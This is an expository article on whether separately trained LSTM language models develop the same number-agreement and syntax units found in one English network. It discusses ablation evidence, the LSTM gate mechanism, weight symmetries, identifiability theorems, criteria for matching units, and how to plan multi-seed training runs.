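# Do separately trained recurrent networks learn the same number-agreement units?

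## Number agreement, LSTM networks and the two units found in one English model

A recurrent neural network reads a text one word at a time and keeps information about what it has read in a list of numbers, which it updates at every word. The best-known kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In the 2010s researchers widely used LSTMs as language models, which assign a probability to every word that could come next. Transformers have since taken over most of that work, but an LSTM language model is small enough for a few people to examine every component. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) did this for an English model in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. The model has 1,300 units, which are numbered components of its LSTM layers, each with its own memory value. The researchers found that the model carried the grammatical number of a distant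 subject (singular or plural) to the verb largely through two of these units.

Their detailed results all come from one network. Training starts from random values for the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between its components, and adjusts them until the network predicts words well. One complete training from a random start is called a run, and the number that fixes its random choices is called the seed. Another seed would have produced a network with the same design, probably about as good at predicting words, but its weights would have been quite different and it might not have had two such units. If most runs produce them, the finding holds for LSTMs trained this way on English text, not just for this network.

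### Agreement across an intervening noun

An English present-tense verb agrees in number with the head noun of its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are", even when the two are not adjacent. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys" although "cabinet" is nearer. A noun in the position of "cabinet" is called an attractor because the verb can wrongly agree with it. English speakers make this mistake much more often when the attractor is plural. Some authors use the term only for nouns that differ in number from the subject. Here it covers any noun in that position, and a sentence is incongruent when the two nouns differ in number.

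Attractors matter because the number of a verb in ordinary text is usually easy to predict. Linzen and colleagues trained a network that received only the nouns of a Wikipedia sentence, in order, and it still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. Agreeing with the most recent noun usually works, but it always fails when that noun is an attractor whose number differs from the subject's.

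Scoring a language model on agreement takes no extra training. The model reads a sentence up to the verb, such as "the boys near the car", and the researcher compares the probabilities it gives to "greet" and "greets". The answer counts as correct if the right form has the higher probability, even if another word is more likely than both. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that always followed the last noun would score 100% on congruent sentences and 0% on incongruent ones, so a score well below 50% suggests a wrong rule rather than missing information.

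Linzen and colleagues were pessimistic about LSTMs trained only to predict the next word. Their own language model fell below chance on the hardest sentences, and a much larger one from Google got 28.5% of verbs wrong after a single attractor. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached the opposite conclusion after a careful search over training settings. Their LSTMs did far better on the same kind of sentence. They could also handle grammatical nonsense sentences, in which random words of the right type replace the content words so that meaning doesn't help. In English, accuracy was 81.0% on original sentences and 74.1% on nonsense ones, the lowest among the four languages tested. Across 68 LSTMs per language, those that predicted text better also tended to be more accurate on agreement.

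Researchers still use the test, although LSTMs are no longer dominant. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) and *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) both test transformers on sentences of the "boys near the car" type, with ten seeds of the same model.

### How an LSTM unit holds a value

Each unit keeps a memory value, C, and passes on an output, h. At every word t the network computes the two as follows:

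C_t = f_t · C_(t−1) + i_t · C̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(C_t)

C̃_t is a candidate for the new memory value and lies between −1 and 1. The other three new symbols are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale whatever they multiply. The forget gate, f_t, sets how much of the old memory is kept. Despite its name, a value of 1 keeps all of the old memory and a value of 0 erases it. The input gate, i_t, sets how much of the candidate is added to the memory. The function tanh then maps the memory into the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate, o_t, sets how much of the result the rest of the network receives at that step.

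When the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, a memory value stays the same for any number of words. Small departures from these settings add up over several words. In "the boys near the car greet", the network reads three words between "boys" and the verb, and a forget gate of 0.8 at each of them would leave about half of the original value (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The network computes the gates afresh at each word. In the notation of Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, the forget gates of a layer are

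f_t = σ(U_f x_t + W_f h_(t−1) + b_f)

where x_t is the input to the layer, h_(t−1) holds the outputs of all the layer's units at the previous word, b_f is a constant for each unit, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The input and output gates have the same form with weights of their own. Because h_(t−1) covers the whole layer, any unit can open or close the gates of any other unit in that layer one word later. In a network with two layers, the second takes the outputs of the first as its input, as PyTorch's *LSTM*, the reference page of a widely used software library, sets out.

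Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) explain in *LSTM* that the first version of the design had only input and output gates, and that the forget gate was added later so that a network could reset its own state. When they compared eight variants on speech, handwriting and music, the forget gate was one of the two components that mattered most.

### The English model and the test sentences

Lakretz and colleagues studied an English model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained and released, and that other researchers have since studied a good deal. Gulordava and colleagues extracted 90 million tokens (words and punctuation marks) from Wikipedia, shuffled the sentences, and used eight times as much text for training as for validation. The training did not single out agreement. The vocabulary holds the 50,000 most frequent words, with a placeholder for everything else. Each word enters as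 a list of 650 numbers and passes through two LSTM layers of 650 units each, and an output layer then gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. Units 1 to 650 are in the first LSTM layer and units 651 to 1,300 are in the second.

Lakretz and colleagues generated the test sentences from fixed templates, filling the slots from small pools: 20 nouns for subjects and objects, 15 verbs, 10 adverbs, 5 prepositions, 10 proper names and 10 location nouns. They chose the words so that no combination would be absurd. The simplest template gives "the boy greets the guy". Three others put one or two adverbs before the verb, as in "the boy openly and deliberately greets the guy". The rest insert a phrase with a second noun, such as "near Pat" or "near the car", and one of these adds an adverb after "near the car". They left out relative clauses, which contain a verb with its own agreement.

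Every template has a singular and a plural version. Where the second noun can vary too, there are four conditions (SS, SP, PS and PP), labelled by the number of the subject and then of the attractor. For example, "The boys near the car greet the guy" is PS. Each condition has 600 sentences. The researchers also ran the model on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected.

The intact network was right at least 98.7% of the time when no second noun intervened. With "near the car" it scored 92.0% in the PS condition and 87.2% in SP, so it made more errors with singular subjects when an attractor intervened. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in English verb forms. "Greet" is the plural form and also the infinitive and the form for "I" and "you", whereas "greets" has a single use, so a network that relies on word frequency will favour the plural. Lakretz,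 Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, add that the plural form often occurs as a noun too.

### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues ablated the network's units one at a time to find where it kept the subject's number. They fixed a unit's activity at zero, reran the tests, and restored the unit before moving on to the next. Two ablations greatly reduced accuracy, those of units 776 and 988, both in the second layer. If the network had spread number thinly over hundreds of units, no single ablation should have had much effect. The table gives percentage accuracy in every condition where either ablation reduced accuracy by 10% or more; a dash marks a smaller reduction or none.

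| Test sentences | Condition | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | S | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | P | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | PS | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | PS | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | PP | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
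| the boy near the cars kindly greets | SP | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | PS | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy only when the subject is plural, and removing unit 988 only when it is singular, so Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit. Together they are the long-range number units. No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the incongruent sentences.

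"Around chance" fairly describes 48.0, 54.2 and 54.0, but it describes 63.7 less accurately. For "near Pat", the intact network was already wrong almost a third of the time. Removing either unit also lowers accuracy when there is no attractor to mislead the network. "Openly and deliberately" contains no noun, yet accuracy there falls by between 16 and 21 points, which suggests that the two units matter for distance as well as for interference. Removing the plural unit also hurts accuracy when both nouns are plural, while removing the singular unit lowers it by less than 10% when both are singular. The paper does not explain that difference.

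Ablating the singular unit had no comparable effect on the Wikipedia sentences, most of which are easy. Lakretz and colleagues take this as a reason to build controlled sentences, because a researcher who tested ablations only on natural text would have found just one of the two units.

### The gate pattern that stores number

Ablation shows that the network depends on a unit, and leaves open what the unit does. Lakretz and colleagues therefore worked out from the LSTM equations how an ideal singular unit would behave, and then plotted the actual gates and memory values, averaged over all the sentences of a condition. For "the boy near the cars greets", the ideal unit goes through five steps:

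1. At "boy", the candidate value C̃ differs according to whether the noun is singular or plural.
2. The input gate opens at "boy", and would have stayed shut for "boys". It then closes until the verb, so that "cars" cannot write anything into the memory.
3. The forget gate drops to 0 at "boy", which clears out whatever the memory held before, and afterwards stays at 1.
4. As a result the memory value is constant from the subject to the verb.
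5. The output gate opens at "cars", the last word before the verb, when the network has to predict the verb's form.

Both real units follow this course, with the roles of singular and plural exchanged for the plural unit, except that the input gate is low but not fully closed at the word straight after the subject. The paper suggests that keeping the gate partly open for one more word may help with compound nouns such as "car park", where the second word carries the number, and that an attractor can hardly appear so soon after the subject. The recorded memory values are consistent with the gate closing late. For singular subjects, the singular unit's memory is below −1 just before the verb. Since no candidate value can go below −1, the network must have written to that memory in more than one step.

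To be useful, a stored number has to affect the probabilities of the right words. The output layer multiplies each unit's output by a separate weight for every word in the vocabulary. For each number unit, the weights for singular verb forms are clearly separated from those for plural forms. The signs of the weights also match how the unit stores number. The singular unit stores "singular" as a negative value, and its weights to forms like "greets" are negative, so the product is positive and raises the probability of "greets". Units 651 and 1300, which the researchers picked arbitrarily, show no such separation. Both number units may be in the second layer because they need direct access to the output.

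### Short-range units

Removing any one unit did little harm in the simple sentences, so the network must also store number outside the two long-range units. To look for it, Lakretz and colleagues excluded those two units and trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the activity of all the other units when the network reads the subject. They then applied the same classifier at every later word of incongruent sentences and scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation of singular from plural, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for getting every case backwards.

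The score stayed fairly high through "the boy near the" and fell to 0 around "cars". A score of 0 means the number information is still there but belongs to the wrong noun. When the researchers trained the classifier on either long-range unit alone, its score stayed high throughout.

They picked out ten such short-range number units in the second layer, all with output weights separated by verb number like those of units 776 and 988. A classifier can predict the number of the latest noun from any one of these units with an AUC above 0.9, and each unit switches when a noun of the other number arrives. Ablating all ten together lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten (p < 0.01 against 1,000 such sets). The network therefore carries number in both short-range and long-range units, but only the long-range units keep the subject's number past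 an attractor. The researchers also observed, but did not measure, that the long-range units nearly always held the correct number even in sentences where the network's verb prediction was wrong. They suspect that the short-range units outweighed the long-range ones in those cases.

### Syntax unit 1150

The gates of units 776 and 988 have to open and close at the right words, which depend on the structure of the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track that structure. They measured it by syntactic depth, roughly the number of phrases that have begun but not yet ended at a given word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are". Depth tends to grow with position in the sentence, so they sampled 4,033 word positions in which depth and position were unrelated.

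A linear regression on the activity of all units predicted depth well on unseen sentences (R² = 0.85). The small group of units with exceptionally large weights in the regression are the candidate syntax units. Ablating this group hurt agreement on sentences with an intervening noun more than ablating random groups of the same size did, though for "the boys near the car greet" the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

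Unit 1150 was the only one of the group whose behavior the authors could interpret. Its activity rises from the subject onwards and falls sharply just after the main verb. This pattern holds when adverbs, a prepositional phrase, or a relative clause with its own verb come between the subject and the main verb, and in longer sentences with two intervening nouns and two intervening verbs.

Unit 1150's connections fit a controlling role. Its weights into the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are extremely positive compared with the other weights into those gates (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations from the mean), and its weights into their input gates are extremely negative (−16.2 and −7.2). While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their stored values and block new ones. When its activity turns negative at the end of the dependency, the effect reverses and the units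 can store a new number. The two number units also inhibit each other, because the weights between them are positive while their activity is negative.

The evidence for this part of the account comes more from weights and activity curves than from interventions. The researchers ablated 1,300 units one at a time, including unit 1150, and ablating that unit alone did not consistently reduce agreement accuracy to chance. Other units must also be able to control the gates, at least partly.

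Chien and colleagues studied the same network. They fed it identical passages after different openings and measured how many words it took for the difference in a unit's activity to fade by half. This took under three words for most units, about three for units 776 and 988, and about seven for unit 1150, which also had more strong connections to other units' input and forget gates than any other unit in the layer. The difference may have faded so quickly in the long-range units 776 and 988 because the shared passages began after a comma and "and", often the start of a new clause, where the previous subject's number is no longer needed.

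A different search method partly supports the finding of two number units. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, trained a program to find a handful of units, and values to set them to at every word, that would make this same network switch to the other verb form. In 25 searches, it selected unit 776 every time and unit 988 in 44% of cases. It also selected units 79 and 498 every time, though neither had stood out in the one-by-one ablations. The methods test different things, since setting a unit's value can change the verb even if the network can do without that unit. Still, the number of units found depends partly on the search method.

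### The footnote on other seeds

Before training, unit 776 differs from its neighbours only by chance. PyTorch, the library behind this model, draws all the weights of an LSTM layer from the same range, about −0.039 to 0.039 for 650 units. Unit 776 became the plural unit during that one training run.

Lakretz and colleagues mention other runs only in a footnote, where they write that they replicated the "key findings" with the same model trained from different seeds and with variants that had different hyperparameters (settings such as layer size or learning rate). They do not say how many networks they used, how accurate the networks were, or which findings count as key. At the end of the paper, they list variation across architectures, hyperparameters and languages as future work. Lakretz and colleagues took up part of this in 2020 with Italian.

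De Cao and colleagues trained five English networks from new seeds with the original code. Their search needed 4.7 units on average to flip the verb, with little variation, but it changed unit values only at the subject. The same version of the search selects neither unit 776 nor unit 988 in the original network, and they think it finds the units that start the memory of number rather than those that hold it. They do not report which units it found in the five new networks or how those units behaved.

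For English, the published record establishes only one network with one singular unit, one plural unit and a syntax unit connected to both. It is not clear how many of the networks mentioned in the footnote had the same arrangement, or whether any of them handled agreement with three number units or with none.

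## What "the same unit" can mean in two separately trained networks

A unit's number, such as 776, is only its position in the stored lists of weights. Suppose a researcher trains the English network again from a new seed and ablates unit 776 to check for a plural unit. The 650 units of the second layer differ only by chance before training, so each is equally likely to become the plural unit. If the new network has exactly one plural unit in that layer, the chance that it is unit 776 is 1 in 650. Ablating unit 776 will therefore probably do little harm, whether or not the network has a plural unit elsewhere.

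According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026), the usual random starting weights favour no ordering of the units, and if two units are swapped before training, they are still swapped after it. The starting weights therefore determine which unit learns which feature. Two runs that share their starting weights and differ only in the order of the training text might keep some of the same numbering, but there is no reason to expect this when the starting weights differ.

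A better question is whether any unit in the new network matches unit 776 in the respects that matter. Answering it requires knowing which differences between two networks affect what they compute.

### Units can trade places

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input. The symmetries of an LSTM follow from its equations. The three gates share the form given above for the forget gate, each with its own U, W and b. The candidate value has the same form with tanh in place of σ, as in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021):

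C̃_t = tanh(U_c x_t + W_c h_(t−1) + b_c)

Every unit has one row in each of the eight matrices (four U and four W), which holds its incoming weights. It also has one column in each of the four W matrices, which holds the weights that read its output. To exchange units 776 and 777 without changing what the network does:

1. Exchange their rows in all eight matrices and their entries in the four b's. Each unit now computes what the other one used to compute.
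2. Exchange their columns in the four W matrices, so that every unit in the layer reads the right value from its new place.
3. Exchange their columns in the output layer, which also reads them. (For two units in the first layer, the U matrices of the second layer take the place of the output layer.)

Both networks' memories start at zero, so they match before the first word. If they match after one word, apart from the exchange, the three steps make them match after the next in the same way. Both networks therefore give every word in every sentence the same probability.

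Any other reordering works the same way. If the matrix P describes the reordering, each U becomes PU, each b becomes Pb, each W becomes PWPᵀ, and the output weights V become VPᵀ. *Universal Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Finn and Harrison, 2024) notes that both the rows and columns of the recurrent weights W are reordered because the same units send and receive signals. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) lists the same rows and columns for LSTMs and stresses that all of them must change together.

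A first-layer unit and a second-layer unit cannot be exchanged in this way, because they receive different inputs. A unit's layer can therefore be consistent across training runs, even though its number, such as 776, is not.

### A unit can change sign

The second symmetry depends on tanh being an odd function, which means that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Take any one unit:

1. Negate the incoming weights and the bias of its candidate value. C̃_t then changes sign at every word.
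2. Leave its gates as they are. They scale the negated values exactly as they scaled the old ones, so the memory becomes −C_t and the output becomes −h_t.
3. Negate every weight that reads the unit's output, in the four W matrices and in the output layer. The two minus signs cancel wherever the network uses the unit.

The weight from the unit to its own candidate belongs to both lists, so it changes sign twice and is unchanged. The gates have no sign to flip. Negating the sum inside a gate would turn f into 1 − f, so an open gate would shut. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) likewise describes an LSTM whose memory changes sign when its input is negated, which works only because the negation leaves its gates unchanged.

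Unit 988, the English network's singular unit, stores "singular" as a negative value and has negative weights to forms like "greets". Flipping the signs of both would leave the network's predictions exactly the same. So a positive value for "singular" in another run doesn't by itself indicate a different mechanism. Researchers can instead compare the product of a unit's value and its output weight, which the flip doesn't change.

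A layer of n units has n! orderings, and each unit can have either sign, so every trained layer has 2ⁿ · n! equivalent versions. For n = 650, that is about 3.8 × 10¹⁷⁴³. The English network's two layers can vary independently, so the whole network has about 1.4 × 10³⁴⁸⁷ equivalent versions.

### Why single units are still worth comparing

Both symmetries keep the content of one unit in one unit, whereas a rotation replaces the values of units with mixtures of them. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* that any invertible matrix can mix the units of a layer without an activation function, as long as the next layer's weights undo the mixing. The units of a linear recurrent network can be mixed in the same way. One such network might hold number in a single unit and another might spread it over all 650, and they would be the same network in different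 coordinates, so asking which unit holds the subject's number would be pointless.

An LSTM's gates can prevent it from storing combinations of its units' values in place of the values themselves, because each gate multiplies only its own unit's memory. Suppose two units both hold the value 1 and have forget gates of 1 and 0. After the next word, they hold 1 and 0. A network that stored the sum and difference of the two values instead would have to go from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1. A forget gate of 0.5 turns the 2 into a 1, but no forget gate can turn a 0 into a 1.

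More generally, if a matrix R mixes the memory, R · diag(f_t) · R⁻¹ must be diagonal in the new network, where diag(f_t) is the matrix with the forget gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When different units have different forget gates, only reordering and rescaling the units meet this condition. The scaling factor a must be 1 or −1, because no other nonzero a satisfies tanh(az) = a · tanh(z) for every z. That leaves the two symmetries already described, reordering units and flipping their signs.

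This argument does not cover units that behave alike. If two units' gates open and close together, and their values stay small enough for tanh to be almost linear, then mixing the two units changes almost nothing. Number could then be encoded in a combination of units rather than in any single one. This doesn't seem to apply to the English network's singular unit, at least for singular subjects, because its memory is then below −1 just before the verb, where tanh is far from linear (tanh(−1) is about −0.76).

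By contrast, Zhao, Walters and Yu also show that an invertible matrix can mix the coordinates of the queries and keys in a transformer's attention layers without changing the layers' output. A single coordinate there therefore means little by itself.

### What Albertini and Sontag proved

So far the argument runs from symmetries to equal behaviour. The converse would be more useful. If two recurrent networks behave identically, do their units have to match one to one? In the early 1990s Albertini and Sontag proved that they do, for networks simpler than LSTMs. Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, treat networks that run in continuous time. The version closer to a language model, which reads one word after another, is the theorem that Albertini and Sontag prove in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. It covers networks of the form

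x_(t+1) = D x_t + φ(A x_t + B u_t)

y_t = V x_t

where u is the input, x holds the values of the units, y is the output and φ is an activation function. D is a diagonal matrix, so each unit keeps a fixed share of its previous value, much like an LSTM unit whose forget gate never changes. The theorem has these conditions:

- φ is smooth and odd, has a nonzero slope at zero and infinitely many nonzero derivatives there, and flattens out far from zero. The function tanh qualifies.
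- Both networks start with all units at zero and give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs.
- Every unit receives some input and affects some output, and no two units have identical or exactly opposite input weights.
- The inputs can steer a linearised version of the network into any state.

Randomly drawn weights meet the last two conditions with probability one. Under these conditions, the two networks have the same number of units, and reordering the units of one network and flipping the signs of some, if necessary, gives the weights of the other.

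A network with a single unit shows why the activation function φ matters. Suppose one network has input weight b and output weight v, a second has weights b′ and v′, and both give the same output, so that vφ(bu) = v′φ(b′u) for every input u. Their slopes at zero must agree, so vb = v′b′. Their third derivatives at zero must also agree, so vb³ = v′b′³ if φ has a nonzero third derivative there, as tanh does. Dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b′², so b′ is either b or −b. If φ were linear, only vb = v′b′ would remain, and b′ could take any nonzero value as long as v′ = vb/b′.

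For the question about unit 776, the theorem describes an ideal case that two training runs never reach. It requires exactly equal outputs, but two runs give at least slightly different probabilities to nearly every word. The theorem does not establish how similar the units must be when the outputs are only close. It also requires equality for every possible input, whereas the English network receives only the vectors of its 50,000 vocabulary items, and it does not cover gates. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) revisits Albertini and Sontag's conditions for LSTMs and concludes that it is hard to establish where an LSTM's outputs reveal its internal state.

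The exceptions of probability zero may matter as well. In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts studies networks with redundant units, such as two units with the same incoming weights, and notes that training does not pick weights at random and may well produce such networks. Redundant units are easy to construct in an LSTM. One can replace a unit whose output is unused with a copy of unit 776, then give each of the two half of unit 776's old outgoing weights. The network still computes exactly the same function, but ablating either copy now removes only half of the plural signal, so a search that ablates one unit at a time could miss both. Two networks can therefore compute the same function and still differ in how many number units a researcher finds.

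### Symmetries that hold only on the task's inputs

*Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the weights of two networks can differ much more when the networks need to agree only on the inputs of a particular task. It constructs an explicit case for a network with one hidden layer, where the task has k inputs and the network has more than k hidden units. If k of the units have linearly independent activities on those inputs, then any change to another unit's weights can be offset by adjusting the outgoing weights of those k units, so that the output on all k inputs stays exactly the same.

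A plain network with 650 hidden units would have this freedom on 600 inputs, the number of sentences in one of Lakretz and colleagues' conditions. This result does not carry over directly to an LSTM, and no network could compensate in this way across 90 million words of training text. But the result is still a good reason not to infer similar units from similar scores on a single set of test sentences.

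Bürgin and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different route. The inputs to a layer often vary in far fewer directions than the layer has weights for, so two units that look different can compute the same thing on every input that actually occurs. For example, a unit with no input from a certain pixel of an image may recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels. Some researchers have built networks with unequal units so that each feature would land on the same unit in every run. Bürgin and colleagues explain that this sometimes fails because units built differently can still compute the same thing. An ordinary LSTM layer has no such built-in differences between its units.

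Of the 2026 studies, *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) is the closest to the present question. It trained small recurrent tanh networks without gates to read eight symbols and repeat them from memory. Dräger rewrote the weights between units as blocks with one-way couplings between and within them, then removed couplings. In one 72-unit network, removing one group of couplings left accuracy at 100%, while removing another cut it to about 64%. A second network, trained under a constraint on its recurrent weights, solved the task equally well and lost no accuracy from the same removals, because it had almost none of those couplings. On three further tasks, with three seeds each, no group of couplings was always safe to remove.

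So two networks can perform equally well but differ in weights that one of them needs. Dräger did not test LSTMs, and the two networks differed in more than their seeds because the second was constrained. Still, the result suggests that requiring matching weights is too strict for two runs that both handle agreement well.

### Standards of sameness

If neither numbering nor exact weights will do, a claim that two networks have "the same unit" has to specify what must match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which a finding about one model might carry over to another, and tries two of them out on attention heads in transformers:

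- **Functional:** components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they are in the same place, either exactly (layer 3) or relatively (halfway up).
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to the same kind of geometric structure in the weights or activity.

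The table applies this to the plural unit, with the standards arranged roughly from strict to loose.

| Standard | What must match unit 776 in the new network | Nearest axis |
|---|---|---|
| Index | A unit with the same number in the same layer | Positional |
| Activity | A unit whose values rise and fall with those of unit 776 on the same sentences, apart from sign | Functional |
| Causal role | A unit whose ablation harms the same sentences, above all those with a plural subject and a singular attractor | Functional |
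| Gate pattern | A unit whose input gate opens at a plural subject and then closes, and whose forget gate stays near 1 until the verb | Functional and relational |
| Shared subspace | A combination of units that carries the same information | Configurational |

The order is only rough, because a unit can pass a stricter test and fail a looser one. Activity, for example, may not distinguish a short-range number unit from a long-range one on most ordinary text, because both can hold the subject's number until the verb when no second noun intervenes. Correlating the activity of units across networks is a standard way to pair them, but here the result will depend heavily on how many incongruent sentences the text contains. Activity also doesn't show whether the network uses a unit, since a unit can track number perfectly while no other part of the network uses that information. Trott makes a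 similar point about attention heads, where the attention pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence of a function.

Comparing units by their causal role deals with this directly, and a unit's sign doesn't affect ablation, because zero stays zero when the sign flips. But ablating one unit may do little damage if another unit duplicates it. The choice of intervention also matters, because De Cao and colleagues' searches found units that ablating one unit at a time had missed.

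The gate pattern also shows how the unit does its job. Sign flips leave gates unchanged, so a researcher can compare the gate curves of two networks directly. A matching pattern is not enough on its own, because a unit could use the same gates to remember something else about the subject, such as whether it is a person. But combined with causal role, the gate pattern seems the most useful standard for asking whether LSTMs repeatedly learn the mechanism found in the English network. This standard allows two imperfect networks to hold different values at some words, but still excludes networks that solve the task in some other way.

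A shared subspace is much easier to find. The output layer receives only the second layer's output, so any network that does well on incongruent sentences must encode the subject's number there just before the verb, in some combination of units. Finding such a combination in two networks is therefore weak evidence that they are alike, unless the researcher also shows that it behaves similarly at earlier words or under ablation.

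Comparing whole patterns of activity can mislead us about whether two networks compute the same function. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) compared networks by how similarly each one represents different inputs. These patterns of similarity could be almost uncorrelated between networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated between networks that computed different functions. One cause is spare units that add activity without affecting the output. The paper's examples are tiny networks with one hidden layer. It also proves that, under certain conditions, choosing the solution with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, so the problem may be less severe for networks whose training penalises large weights.

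Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, go further and ask only whether two models follow the same algorithm, without needing to identify it. Their method makes variants of each model by altering components that do not matter for the task, then checks whether a model's internal activity is closer to its own variants' activity than to the other model's. They tested it on transformers built to detect whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the built-in algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. The agreement score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. By this standard, an LSTM with three long-range number units might count as the same as one with two. That may be right about the algorithm, but it does not establish whether the individual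 units are the same.

The table has no row for two of Trott's axes, the relational and the developmental, in their pure form. The relational axis concerns wiring, such as the strong weights from syntax unit 1150 into the gates of both number units. Those weights change sign if unit 1150 does, so another run could have strongly negative weights in the same place and work identically. Researchers therefore have to compare the effects of the weights, for instance whether the syntax unit holds the forget gates open until the verb appears. For the developmental axis, Lakretz and colleagues describe only the finished network. To see whether number units emerge at the same stage in every run, a researcher has to save each network's weights at intervals during training.

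## Training the set of networks: what to vary, what to hold fixed, how many runs

To find out whether other runs produce units like 776 and 988, a researcher needs a set of networks that differ only by chance. If the networks also learned from different text, for example, the text could explain any difference between their units. Every run should therefore use the same training text, vocabulary, architecture, hyperparameters and stopping rule.

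### What to hold fixed

Arehalli and Linzen (2024), in *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints*, trained five LSTMs on 80 million words of Wikipedia, five on about a million words of the Wall Street Journal, and five on both. All 15 networks had the same design, but the size and genre of the training text changed the pattern of their agreement errors.

van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, trained an earlier and much larger set of 125 LSTMs, five for each combination of five layer sizes and five amounts of text. The five networks in each combination differed in both their seed and the selection of Wikipedia text they learned from. The error bars in the paper's graphs therefore combine the effects of text and seed, and can't be used to measure how much LSTMs trained on the same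 text vary from seed to seed. This hardly mattered for the paper's own question, whether more units or more text improve agreement (beyond 400 units per layer, more units made no difference).

van Schijndel and colleagues did give all 125 networks the same vocabulary of 28,438 words. This matters when comparing perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 55 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 55 equally likely words. Predicting from a smaller vocabulary is easier, because a single placeholder stands for all the missing words. In the 2024 study, the networks trained on the Wall Street Journal had perplexities of 55 to 56 and those trained on Wikipedia about 68, although the Wikipedia networks had seen 80 times as much text. The two groups differed in vocabulary and test text, so the figures do not show which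 predicted better.

Dropout is a hyperparameter that needs particular care. It sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. A higher dropout rate might therefore lead a network to spread information about number over more units, and the comparison is meant to measure that spread.

The stopping rule can be a fixed amount of training or a test of progress. Arehalli and Linzen trained their Wikipedia networks for 12 passes through the text, while van Schijndel and colleagues trained each network until it converged. Unlike a fixed number of passes, a progress test will let some runs train for longer than others, so a researcher who uses one should report when each run stopped.

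### What the seed changes

Training an LSTM language model has three main sources of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the text, and the values that dropout sets to zero. Which of these a seed controls depends on the code. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, reports that the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout, but a setting in the training software kept the order of the data the same in all three runs. The experiments in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fixed the order on purpose, "as is often done in practice", partly because it made loading the data faster.

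Twenty runs with a single text order can only show what LSTMs learn from the text in that order. For the broadest claim, all three sources should vary. In a recurrent network, the order also affects which words the training signal can connect. van Schijndel and colleagues, for example, let the signal reach back over 35 words at a time. Shuffling the sentences of a text cut into such stretches moves the cuts, so some subjects are no longer in the same stretch as their verbs.

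Using separate seeds for starting weights and data order lets their effects be measured separately. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports such a comparison for a transformer with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights), with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the final loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both should have given about 0.0105. The measured value is probably lower because training amplifies small differences, so either source alone is enough to produce most of the spread. But with only five runs, the 95% interval for each standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so the three true values could easily be equal.

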